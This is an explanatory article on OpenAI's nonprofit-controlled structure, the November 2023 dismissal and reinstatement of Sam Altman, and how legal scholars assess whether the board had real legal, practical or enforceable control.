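# Legal scholars on whether OpenAI's nonprofit board had real control

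## OpenAI's capped-profit structure and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 the charity governed a for-profit business, which raised billions of dollars from investors. On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within five days it agreed to take him back, and most of its members left.

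Since OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, scholars of nonprofit and corporate law have disagreed about whether it had real control of the company. Some think the board's powers were intact but it could not enforce its decisions. Others think the arrangement with investors had already made those powers ineffective. Still others think the board had too much power and used it badly.

The charity, usually called the "OpenAI nonprofit", was legally named OpenAI, Inc. in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when the business under it turned into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns).

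### Why a charity has directors but no owners

A nonprofit corporation may earn money, pay salaries and own companies, but it has no owners because it may not distribute its surplus to them. In a business corporation, the shareholders put up capital, receive the profits and elect the directors. A charity's assets must serve the purpose written into its founding document, the certificate of incorporation. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) that if a Delaware charity closes, federal tax law requires that whatever remains after its debts go to another charity, or to a government for public purposes.

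The board that ran OpenAI's nonprofit was self-perpetuating. There were no shareholders to elect the directors, so they chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that this is normal for nonprofit corporations. But putting such a board in charge of a business with profit-seeking investors was unusual.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the body they serve. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, explains the nonprofit version in Fast Company Middle East's *A management expert explains how OpenAI's nonprofit-corporate hybrid model works*. Care means making decisions diligently, and loyalty means avoiding or dealing with conflicts of interest. A charity's directors also owe a duty of obedience, or duty to the mission, which requires them to pursue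 the charity's stated purpose.

Directors' legal duties matter more if someone can enforce them in court. Shareholders of a business corporation can sue its directors on the company's behalf, but a charity has no shareholders, and the members of the public it serves usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a claim. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who supervises charities. OpenAI's nonprofit was supervised by the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to both officials from legal experts, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees, relies on the officials' power to enforce the directors' duty to the mission.

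### The structure of 2019

The OpenAI nonprofit raised about $130 million in donations, according to that letter. Its leaders concluded that building advanced AI would take billions of dollars, mostly for computing power, and that donors would not give that much. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, a for-profit business under the nonprofit in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit. By 2023, the arrangement had four levels.

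At the top stood OpenAI, Inc., the charity, with its board. It had no investors.

The charity wholly owned the company directly below it, OpenAI GP LLC, and the board acted through that company. "GP" stands for "general partner", the partner that manages the business in a limited partnership. The limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits but do not run the business. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of the partnership on the next level down. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz add that it was also the manager of the operating company at the bottom, so the board controlled both levels through a single company.

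The partnership was OpenAI LP. Its limited partners were the investors and employees, and in 2019 it employed most of the staff, then around 100 people. OpenAI later moved the operating business down a level in the corporate structure. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes OpenAI's own diagram of the later arrangement, in which the partnership's place is taken by a holding company that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors.

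OpenAI Global, LLC, the operating company, was at the bottom of the structure. The partnership or holding company owned the majority of the operating company, and Microsoft owned the rest. Fortune (2019) reported that the first investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, much of it as cloud computing rather than cash.

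Sources put Microsoft's stake at 49% but disagree about what it was 49% of. Fried and Reiter call it equity. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe a right to receive up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain part of its investment, which they contrast with traditional ownership. The diagram used the phrase "minority economic interest". A share of profits is the better description. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also reports that investors under the old structure were entitled only to a share of profits, and they did not all hold ordinary stock until 2025. Under either description, the 49% gave Microsoft no vote on who sat on the charity's board.

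No other investor had a board seat either, including the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global, according to Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Shareholders who dislike a board's decision can normally vote the directors out. At OpenAI, investors could complain, or withhold future money if their contracts allowed it.

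### The profit cap

OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the amount invested, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. Its announcement set the multiple at 100 for the first round. A first-round investor who put in $10 million, the figure TechCrunch used to explain the scheme on the day of the announcement, could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

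OpenAI negotiated the profit cap with each investor and said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in future rounds, though later accounts often say that every investor's returns were capped at 100 times their investment. In 2021, Altman put the multiple in the "single digits", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

The cap limited investors' returns but did not allocate votes. The board's authority over the business came from its ownership of the general partner and would have been the same with any cap or none. The cap also did little to change what investors wanted before their stakes reached the limit, because until then each additional dollar of profit was worth as much to them as it would have been in an ordinary company.

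### 17 to 22 November 2023

On the morning of Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked for the business: Altman; Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In March 2019, five of the board's eight members had come from outside the company, so by 2023 the outsiders had lost their majority. Ebrahim notes that the nonprofit sector regards it as a conflict of interest for directors to be paid by the organisation they oversee.

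At noon, Sutskever and the three outside directors, who formed a majority of the board, told Altman on a video call that he was removed as chief executive and as a director. Brockman was not on the call. The board stated publicly that day that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). Fried and Reiter collect the reasons that journalists later reported: worry that Altman was releasing products too fast and too secretively, and a quarrel with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its competitor Anthropic. They acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives.

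Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but kept him in his job at the company, and he resigned the same day.

Over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

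On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors wrote to staff that they stood by Altman's dismissal. Hours later Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

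By Monday 20 November more than nine in ten OpenAI employees had signed a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Fried and Reiter put the number of signatories at 700 of 770 employees, Confino at more than 700 of roughly 750, and Fan and Nguyen at nearly 670 of 700. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal three days earlier and publicly expressed regret for his role in it.

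The board gave in late on 21 November, California time, as Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*. Altman would return as chief executive but not, for the moment, as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Of the six directors in place on 17 November, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

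The formal handover came on 29 November, when Altman and Taylor published their messages to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Microsoft would have an observer on the new board, who could attend meetings but not vote. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft gave up its observer seat that July, while competition regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI.

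### Three meanings of control

Whether the board controlled OpenAI in November 2023 depends on what "control" means, and the scholars who write about the episode do not all use the word in the same sense.

Control can mean formal authority, the decision-making power that a board has under the law and its governing documents. The directors plainly exercised this authority on 17 November, when they removed the chief executive without asking any investor. Everyone involved treated the post as vacant, and the board then appointed two people in turn to fill it.

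Control can also mean the practical ability to make a decision hold when employees, investors or partners resist it. Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. The directors themselves agreed to reverse it, without a court order or shareholder vote, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing the board's legal authority with its ability to enforce its decisions. Fried and Reiter write that the charity's directors had "full control" of the operating company, while Fan and Nguyen write that the Altman episode demonstrated "the limits of board authority". Both can be right, since Fried and Reiter are describing what the directors were entitled to do with the company, and Fan and Nguyen are describing what happened to the dismissal once investors and employees fought it.

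Many nonprofit lawyers are concerned instead with an enforceable duty, one that someone outside the board can ask a court to uphold. A board with wide authority and great practical strength may still face nobody who can hold it to its purpose, and a board that is weak in a crisis may still be answerable to an attorney general for what it gives away under pressure. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz are worried about this kind of control when they write that even the most careful structure is "for naught" unless directors fulfil their fiduciary duties, and urge some government authority to stay alert. Legal enforcement played little visible part in the five days of November, when the pressure on the directors came from people who wanted Altman back and did not need a court to get him.

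## What the legal documents gave the board

In the months after Altman's return, three specialists in nonprofit and tax law, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, analysed the board's legal position in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (*Tax Notes Federal*, 2024). They summarised their analysis in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, published on a Columbia Law School blog on 5 March 2024. They treat OpenAI as a group of entities that existed to carry out a charity's purposes, and they trace who could give orders at each level and whose interests those orders had to serve.

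### How the board's authority reached the company

The board controlled both the partnership and the operating company through OpenAI GP LLC. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, when investors and employees took their stakes, they signed a partnership agreement that capped their returns, put the partnership under the charity's board and committed it to the charity's purposes. In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), Chan Loui and Horwitz also wrote that the operating company had its own duty to advance those purposes.

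OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the charity. Aprill and Horwitz (2025) explain in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* that a charity's director must act in good faith and in a way that he or she reasonably believes to be best for the charity given its purposes, even at the expense of other goals or other entities. Those goals could include making the organisation larger or richer, and at OpenAI the other entities included the business that made ChatGPT. A charity's founding documents may modify this duty but cannot nullify it, so OpenAI could not have removed it to reassure investors.

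OpenAI also limited who could vote. Under the rules it announced in 2019, which *Not for Private Gain* quotes, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Altman held no equity directly, as Fan and Nguyen note, and had only a small indirect interest through an investment fund, so a test based on equity did little to separate the board from the chief executive it supervised.

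These arrangements left the board free to put the mission first but did not settle what the mission required in a given case, so Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz conclude that the structure was only as effective as the directors made it. They add that a new board that wanted to take OpenAI in another direction could try to dissolve the charity or change its purposes, but it would have to follow the bylaws and state law, which typically require notice to regulators. Delaware courts also treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes, not just to charity in general.

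### Two wordings of the charitable purpose

A duty to pursue a purpose is only as definite as the purpose, and scholars quote two versions of OpenAI's.

The older one comes from the certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, where the founders stated the purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". They added that the technology would benefit the public and that the corporation would seek to make it open source when applicable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reproduces this text. The Columbia post also quotes it but leaves out the word "funding", which makes it sound as if the charity would do the research itself rather than fund it.

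OpenAI filed amended articles on 23 April 2020. The purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not to advance "the private gain of any person". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. *Not for Private Gain* relies on this version of the articles, which was in force when the board dismissed Altman.

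The difference affects what a director could justify. Under the 2015 text, a board that let its research company collapse would have had to explain how it was still funding research. Under the 2020 text, building AI is one means among several. The signatories emphasize this, and they quote Brockman saying in 2019 that OpenAI's goal was to make sure AGI went well for the world, not to be the one to build it. They also point to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles in which OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first.

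The documents gave some support to the director who said in November 2023 that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. They do not establish whether destroying it would have served humanity. A court would start with the text. Delaware courts give a certificate its plain meaning and turn to outside evidence only if it is ambiguous, while California courts admit such evidence more readily. Under either approach, a phrase as broad as "benefits all of humanity" gives directors wide discretion.

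### Why investors had no claim to come first

In an ordinary company, investors who lose money because of a board's decision can argue that the directors owed them loyalty. OpenAI's agreements removed most of the basis for that argument.

Delaware gives partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) wide freedom to write their own rules. Their agreements may expand, restrict or eliminate the fiduciary duties that a general partner or manager would otherwise owe to investors, although the parties must still carry out the contract in good faith. OpenAI used that freedom in its operating agreement. A May 2025 follow-up letter to *Not for Private Gain* quotes the agreement as giving the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI announced in 2019 that every investor and employee had to accept this priority,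 "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Asked that day why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, Brockman answered that it needed custom rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter.

OpenAI similarly reported in a 2021 tax return, quoted in Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz's *Tax Notes* article, that the partnership agreement gave "priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". "Exempt purposes" are the charitable purposes for which an organisation receives its tax exemption.

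The most famous line in the operating agreement advises investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. That line warns of risk but doesn't by itself take away anyone's rights. The legal effect comes from the clause that ranks the mission above profit. If the board had held back a profitable product for a year to test its safety, an investor might have been able to prove a large loss. But the investor would still have had to explain why the directors owed it an earlier release after it had signed an agreement that put the mission first.

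In *Enterprise Foundations*, the law professor Darryll Jones asks whether a charity that controls a business must use its control for charitable ends or owes duties to the other shareholders, "who are in it for the money". He thinks shareholders of a public benefit corporation have no grounds to complain when the charity sacrifices profit for public benefit, since they knew what they were buying. OpenAI's investors before 2025 had even less reason to complain, because they had explicitly agreed to rank public benefit above profit.

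The board could consider the interests of investors and employees, but only when doing so advanced the mission. OpenAI later treated this restriction as real. In December 2024, while arguing for a new structure, it complained that the existing one did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

Fan and Nguyen read the documents in much the same way. In their account, the nonprofit had the final say, and its directors had to put safe and broadly beneficial AGI ahead of investors' profits. They also point out that the board decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI, after which Microsoft's licences and commercial terms would no longer apply. This power was potentially worth more than any of the others. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars but could not elect the directors who would make that decision.

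Tax law supports the same order of priority. Horwitz told Fortune (2024) that when the two sides of a joint venture between a nonprofit and a business conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority. The best-known rule of this kind comes from a 1998 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling on nonprofit hospitals that put all their hospital assets into a venture with a for-profit partner. According to Aprill and Horwitz, the charity had to keep majority control, with the power to make major decisions for charitable ends, and its charitable purpose had to override any duty to maximise profits.

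Like the hospital charity, OpenAI's charity by 2023 pursued its purpose mainly through a business with outside investors, and the sentence in its tax return closely follows the IRS's condition. However, the penalty for letting private interests take over falls on the charity itself, which risks losing its tax exemption. The rule therefore gives directors a strong reason to resist investors but no power to stop them.

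### Who can enforce the duty to the mission

Horwitz said that keeping the promise made to the public is the job of "the board first, and then the regulators and the court", as quoted in the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits' *Changing OpenAI’s nonprofit structure could have big consequences*. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, typically only directors and the attorney general can sue over a breach of the board's duties.

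Donors usually cannot sue to enforce a charity's duties. Some states may let them, but Delaware does not, under a 1979 decision involving the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The people a charity serves usually cannot sue either. Aprill and Horwitz report that when students sue to make their universities sell investments in particular countries or industries, judges routinely dismiss the cases for lack of standing. Courts sometimes hear a party with a "special interest", meaning a stake in the charity's conduct that sets it apart from the general public. *Not for Private Gain* argues that such parties should be able to enforce OpenAI's duty alongside its directors and the attorneys general. But few people could show a special interest when the beneficiary is all of humanity.

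That leaves the attorneys general. In the leading Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and it placed the burden of protecting beneficiaries on the attorney general. An act that clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets is *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's legal powers) and does not bind it, even if directors with no personal interest approved it. A California statute gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that charities comply with their articles.

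The May 2025 letter in *Not for Private Gain* argues that these powers made OpenAI's mission enforceable. The operating agreement required the company to put the mission first. The charity's board could make the company comply because it managed the company, and the attorneys general could hold the board to its duty. They had no direct authority to make a for-profit company put purpose over profit, so they could enforce the mission only through the board. The signatories therefore feared any change, such as the one OpenAI then proposed, that would replace the charity's powers as manager with a shareholder's votes.

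The argument is sound, but it establishes only that an attorney general could have sued. Aprill and Horwitz warn that attorneys general may lack the resources to enforce the law and that, when they do act, they tend to pursue self-dealing, perhaps because it is easier to spot and prosecute. A case against the directors who took Altman back would have been harder. The state would have had to show that they betrayed the mission, and they could have answered that the company would do little for humanity with almost no researchers. Courts also generally defer to decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest, which would have protected the decision to dismiss Altman as well.

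In their April letter, the signatories, who are campaigners, list promises that OpenAI had reportedly broken, such as a pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. They acknowledge that a reader might take the list as proof that the structure did not work. They reply that the authorities can enforce a legal commitment, and that enforcement is the remedy when one is broken. Yet they also ask the attorneys general to ensure that the board has its own staff, budget and flow of information, which amounts to admitting that directors with a clear legal duty may still be unable to perform it.

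Attorneys general sometimes intervene forcefully. In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker, tried to sell its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to block the sale, citing the harm it could do to the company's home town, and the trustees gave up. Jones quotes research estimating that the intervention destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. Fisher's success shows that an attorney general can have real power over a charity's board, though critics may doubt that he used it well.

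### Two meanings of "unenforceable"

A court order like the one Fisher obtained in the Hershey case would not have helped OpenAI's board in November 2023. That order stopped trustees from going ahead with a sale they wanted, whereas OpenAI's directors had already fired Sam Altman and faced resistance from employees and investors.

People who call the board's authority unenforceable are wrong on paper if they mean that nobody could compel the directors to pursue the mission, because two attorneys general could have asked a court to do it. They are right if they mean that the directors could not make their decision hold against a workforce that refused to accept it, though this is true of almost any board, because no law gives boards that power. Employees who had agreed to put the Charter first had accepted that they might lose money, but they had not promised to stay. American courts do not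 order people to keep working for an employer, and California generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Investors had given up any claim to come first, but nothing in the published terms required them to support the board's choice of chief executive.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, blurred this distinction in a letter to California's attorney general. It said the for-profit side had won a fight with the nonprofit, despite what the law and the governance structure required. The directors had a legal duty to put the mission first, but the employees who threatened to leave did not, and they broke no law by winning.

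The distinction also clarifies Fan and Nguyen's main criticism, that the board "lacked strong enforcement mechanisms" against a dominant chief executive and had no clear accountability to outsiders. The first part is true of the board's practical control, but better drafting could not have fully fixed that weakness. The second part concerns the enforceable duty. Making the board answer to more outsiders would have made it easier to sue but would not have strengthened it against its staff.

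American law could do more to protect such boards. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business*, a comparative study by Eldar and Ørberg whose abstract Jones reproduces, finds that the United States strictly limits private foundations but lets other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against outside investors. Eldar and Ørberg would require more independence from investors who have a financial interest in the business. That might make a board more willing to hold out, but employees could still quit.

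### What OpenAI did not publish

All of these readings depend on extracts. The operating agreement would list the charity's management powers over the company, but it was not publicly available as of May 2025, according to the follow-up letter in *Not for Private Gain*. OpenAI had released selected passages in its 2019 announcement and on its website, and had briefly described the partnership agreement in its tax return. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz did not know what share of the partnership the general partner owned. The structure diagram on OpenAI's website was slightly out of date by October 2023, according to a court filing that month.

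The gaps matter most for the investors' rights. Large investors often negotiate a right to approve major transactions or changes to the governing agreement, and such a right could have narrowed the board's authority without affecting its power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI said publicly that Microsoft had no control rights, but outside scholars could not check that against the full agreement.

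## What scholars infer from Altman's return

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and he accepts this. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports a 2024 podcast clip in which he said that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called that a governance failure of its own. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he added that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

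Scholars who explain the reversal start from the same facts. The dismissal took effect at once, no court overturned it, and the directors negotiated their own exit. Until recently, scholars had to guess what the directors had been thinking. Sworn accounts then became available through a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, brought the suit, which went to trial in California in 2026.

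### Directors who could not supervise the chief executive

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz defended the board in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (March 2024). They wrote that most of the directors who removed Altman had no financial interest in the business, and that the directors seemed worried they were losing the ability to supervise him. If so, they wrote, the directors were "acting responsibly". On this view, a charity's directors may remove a chief executive when they can no longer find out whether he is pursuing the mission, even if they cannot prove that he has betrayed it.

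The three authors could only infer what the directors knew, but later testimony supports their inference. Helen Toner said in a video deposition that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to directors not being told things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Tasha McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on managers keeping the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise sharply, the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

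Ilya Sutskever told the court that he had spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He put the evidence in a 52-page memo to the three outside directors. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

These witnesses had all voted to dismiss Altman, so they had reason to justify it, and Altman denied trying to deceive the board. But the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the episode, also traced the dismissal to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the firm ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances as causes. According to the summary OpenAI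 published, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board can lawfully dismiss an executive without being required to do so.

The dismissal took legal effect and the reasons for it concerned oversight, as one would expect if the board's powers were real and the directors used them properly. But that does not by itself explain why the directors gave way. The testimony also suggests a weakness that existed long before November 2023. The board had the authority to delay ChatGPT's launch, but it could not use that authority if nobody told it about the launch.

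### Employees and Microsoft as "superstakeholders"

Other scholars think that OpenAI's structure had left the board with little power before the directors tried to use it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* develops this argument most fully. Its title comes from a theory of public companies by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder plans to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision to sell will not determine whether the bid succeeds, so even those who dislike pollution accept the offer. Managers who want to keep control therefore adopt the polluting strategy before any bidder appears.

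Hart and Zingales suggest moving power from shareholders to a protected board, and OpenAI had done something similar. *Amoral Drift* argues that this protected the board from the wrong people. OpenAI denied its investors votes, but it gave its employees and Microsoft large stakes in future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they shared an investor's interest in profit and also controlled something OpenAI could not replace. The employees had scarce skills, and Microsoft had the computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

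The employees had a lot of money at stake that week. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at an $86 billion valuation, and Altman's dismissal derailed it, according to *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Staff had few other chances to sell. *Amoral Drift* adds that some investors were considering writing their stakes down to zero. With Altman back, the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

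In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Rose Chan Loui explained that the charity's original staff had moved to the for-profit business and acquired interests in it, leaving almost nobody at the charity except its directors. The charity reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors valued the business at $157 billion in 2024. She therefore gave little weight to all the employees wanting Altman back. She had also defended the dismissal, so she evidently thinks that a board can use its powers properly and still be defeated by the workforce.

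The corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita puts more weight on capital. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he argued that even inventive governance would struggle to restrain the profit motive in a company that needed so much money. Matteo Gatti sets out the reasoning in a review for Jotwell. Investors could not vote OpenAI's directors out, but Microsoft could hire Altman and his colleagues, which amounted to buying the company without paying its shareholders. A company that closed every such gap would have trouble raising money, because investors would prefer a rival that left the question of profit open. Tallarita allowed that a watertight design might be possible, but said "no corporate planner has come up with one" (quoted in Board Agenda, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023).

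The order of events fits the argument about employees better than the argument about capital. The directors held out against investors and Microsoft all weekend and gave way only after nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave. Microsoft's money still mattered, because its offer of jobs made the threat believable. But no investor had to refuse OpenAI a new round of funding that week, so the episode is little evidence for or against Tallarita's claim about raising capital. Stronger evidence for that claim came in 2024, when investors put in $6.6 billion. According to Chan Loui, the terms let them reclaim the money if OpenAI didn't complete its restructuring within two years.

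It is harder to show that the employees acted because of their equity. They might have followed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board was wrong. Sutskever, who also changed sides, testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. *Amoral Drift* concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened. If equity was decisive, employees paid only a salary should have been less willing to leave, but OpenAI had no comparable group of such employees to test this.

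The chapter's proposed remedies show how hard the problem would be to fix. A company could tie employees' shares to safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety. A typical award also pays out after three years, while some dangers might take decades to appear. The company could pay more in cash, but start-ups rarely have enough.

### Employees as enforcers of the mission

In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the employees' letter. They ask why businesses controlled by nonprofits often do well without shareholders to watch the managers, and argue that a sincere purpose attracts people who care about it and who then hold the leadership accountable. OpenAI is one of their main examples. They point out that employees accused the board of having "undermined our mission and company", and they treat the threatened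 walkout as a check on a misguided decision.

In Hwang and Lund's account, the board resented being left out of discussions after Altman met investors in the Middle East, and Sutskever felt slighted when a colleague was promoted to his level. When Altman sought an apology for Toner's paper, which described "frantic corner-cutting" after ChatGPT's release, the directors suspected him of turning them against one another. Hwang and Lund conclude that the structure let the board make a drastic move "justified by little more than their bruised egos".

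The testimony makes that conclusion hard to defend. Personal grievances may have played a part, but a board that learns about its company's best-known product from social media also has a complaint about oversight. Hwang and Lund also write that a typical corporation would never dismiss a productive chief executive for lack of candour. Ordinary boards do sometimes dismiss executives who mislead them, although they usually prepare more carefully.

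Hwang and Lund contrast OpenAI with Amazon, which refused when more than 450 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking it to stop selling facial recognition software to the police. They suggest that employees can enforce an organization's purpose more easily where no shareholders are demanding profit. But the Amazon signatories were a tiny fraction of hundreds of thousands of employees, whereas more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed. A threat to quit from nearly the entire staff would probably have worked at a conventional company too.

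OpenAI employees have sometimes left over the mission. Hwang and Lund note that a group who thought the company had become too commercial left in 2021 and founded Anthropic. In November 2023, however, employees who believed that OpenAI needed Altman had both the mission and money as reasons to want him back, so a signature on the letter cannot show which mattered more. Hwang and Lund accept that enforcement by employees can be harmful as well as useful.

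### Directors who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter think the problem was that OpenAI's board had too much power. They call its self-perpetuating directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who may override investors for the sake of a mission. They also call such directors "agents without principals", meaning that nobody with money at risk can replace them, not that they have no legal duties.

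Critics of such boards, including Tallarita, usually argue that they will do too little because they need investors' money and employees' cooperation. Fried and Reiter reply that boards may also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure or reward, so directors have no clear incentive to pursue it well. They may harm both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

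Their main comparison is with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to create a separate board, and most of its members would choose their own successors. This board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

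In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the directors thought that selling ice cream there conflicted with the social mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised counter-boycotts, and the two sides went to court. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and let the licensee sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its control. The directors' decision had therefore harmed Unilever and helped bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

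Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put investors at risk by dismissing Altman, apparently in part because they thought he was unsafe. Altman returned, most of the directors left, and researchers known for caution later departed, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both founded competitors. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, gave this some support when she said at the trial that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

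The comparison has several limits, some of which Fried and Reiter acknowledge. They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with those investors' interests. The third is Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians. Their case therefore rests on two companies, one of which went twenty years without a public breakdown. Unlike OpenAI's board, the Ben & Jerry's directors could not control the company's money or staff. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts they describe.

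Fried and Reiter's account of OpenAI also relies on safety being the motive for Altman's dismissal, which the evidence only partly supports. If WilmerHale was right that safety did not prompt the dismissal, Altman's return did not reverse a safety decision. They allow for this, writing of the directors that "perhaps they just did not like him", and say that double trouble followed whatever the motive. But the claim that the board achieved the opposite of its aim depends on what the aim was. McCauley's testimony supports a middle position, in which the directors did not object to any particular product but doubted that they could judge safety from the information Altman gave them.

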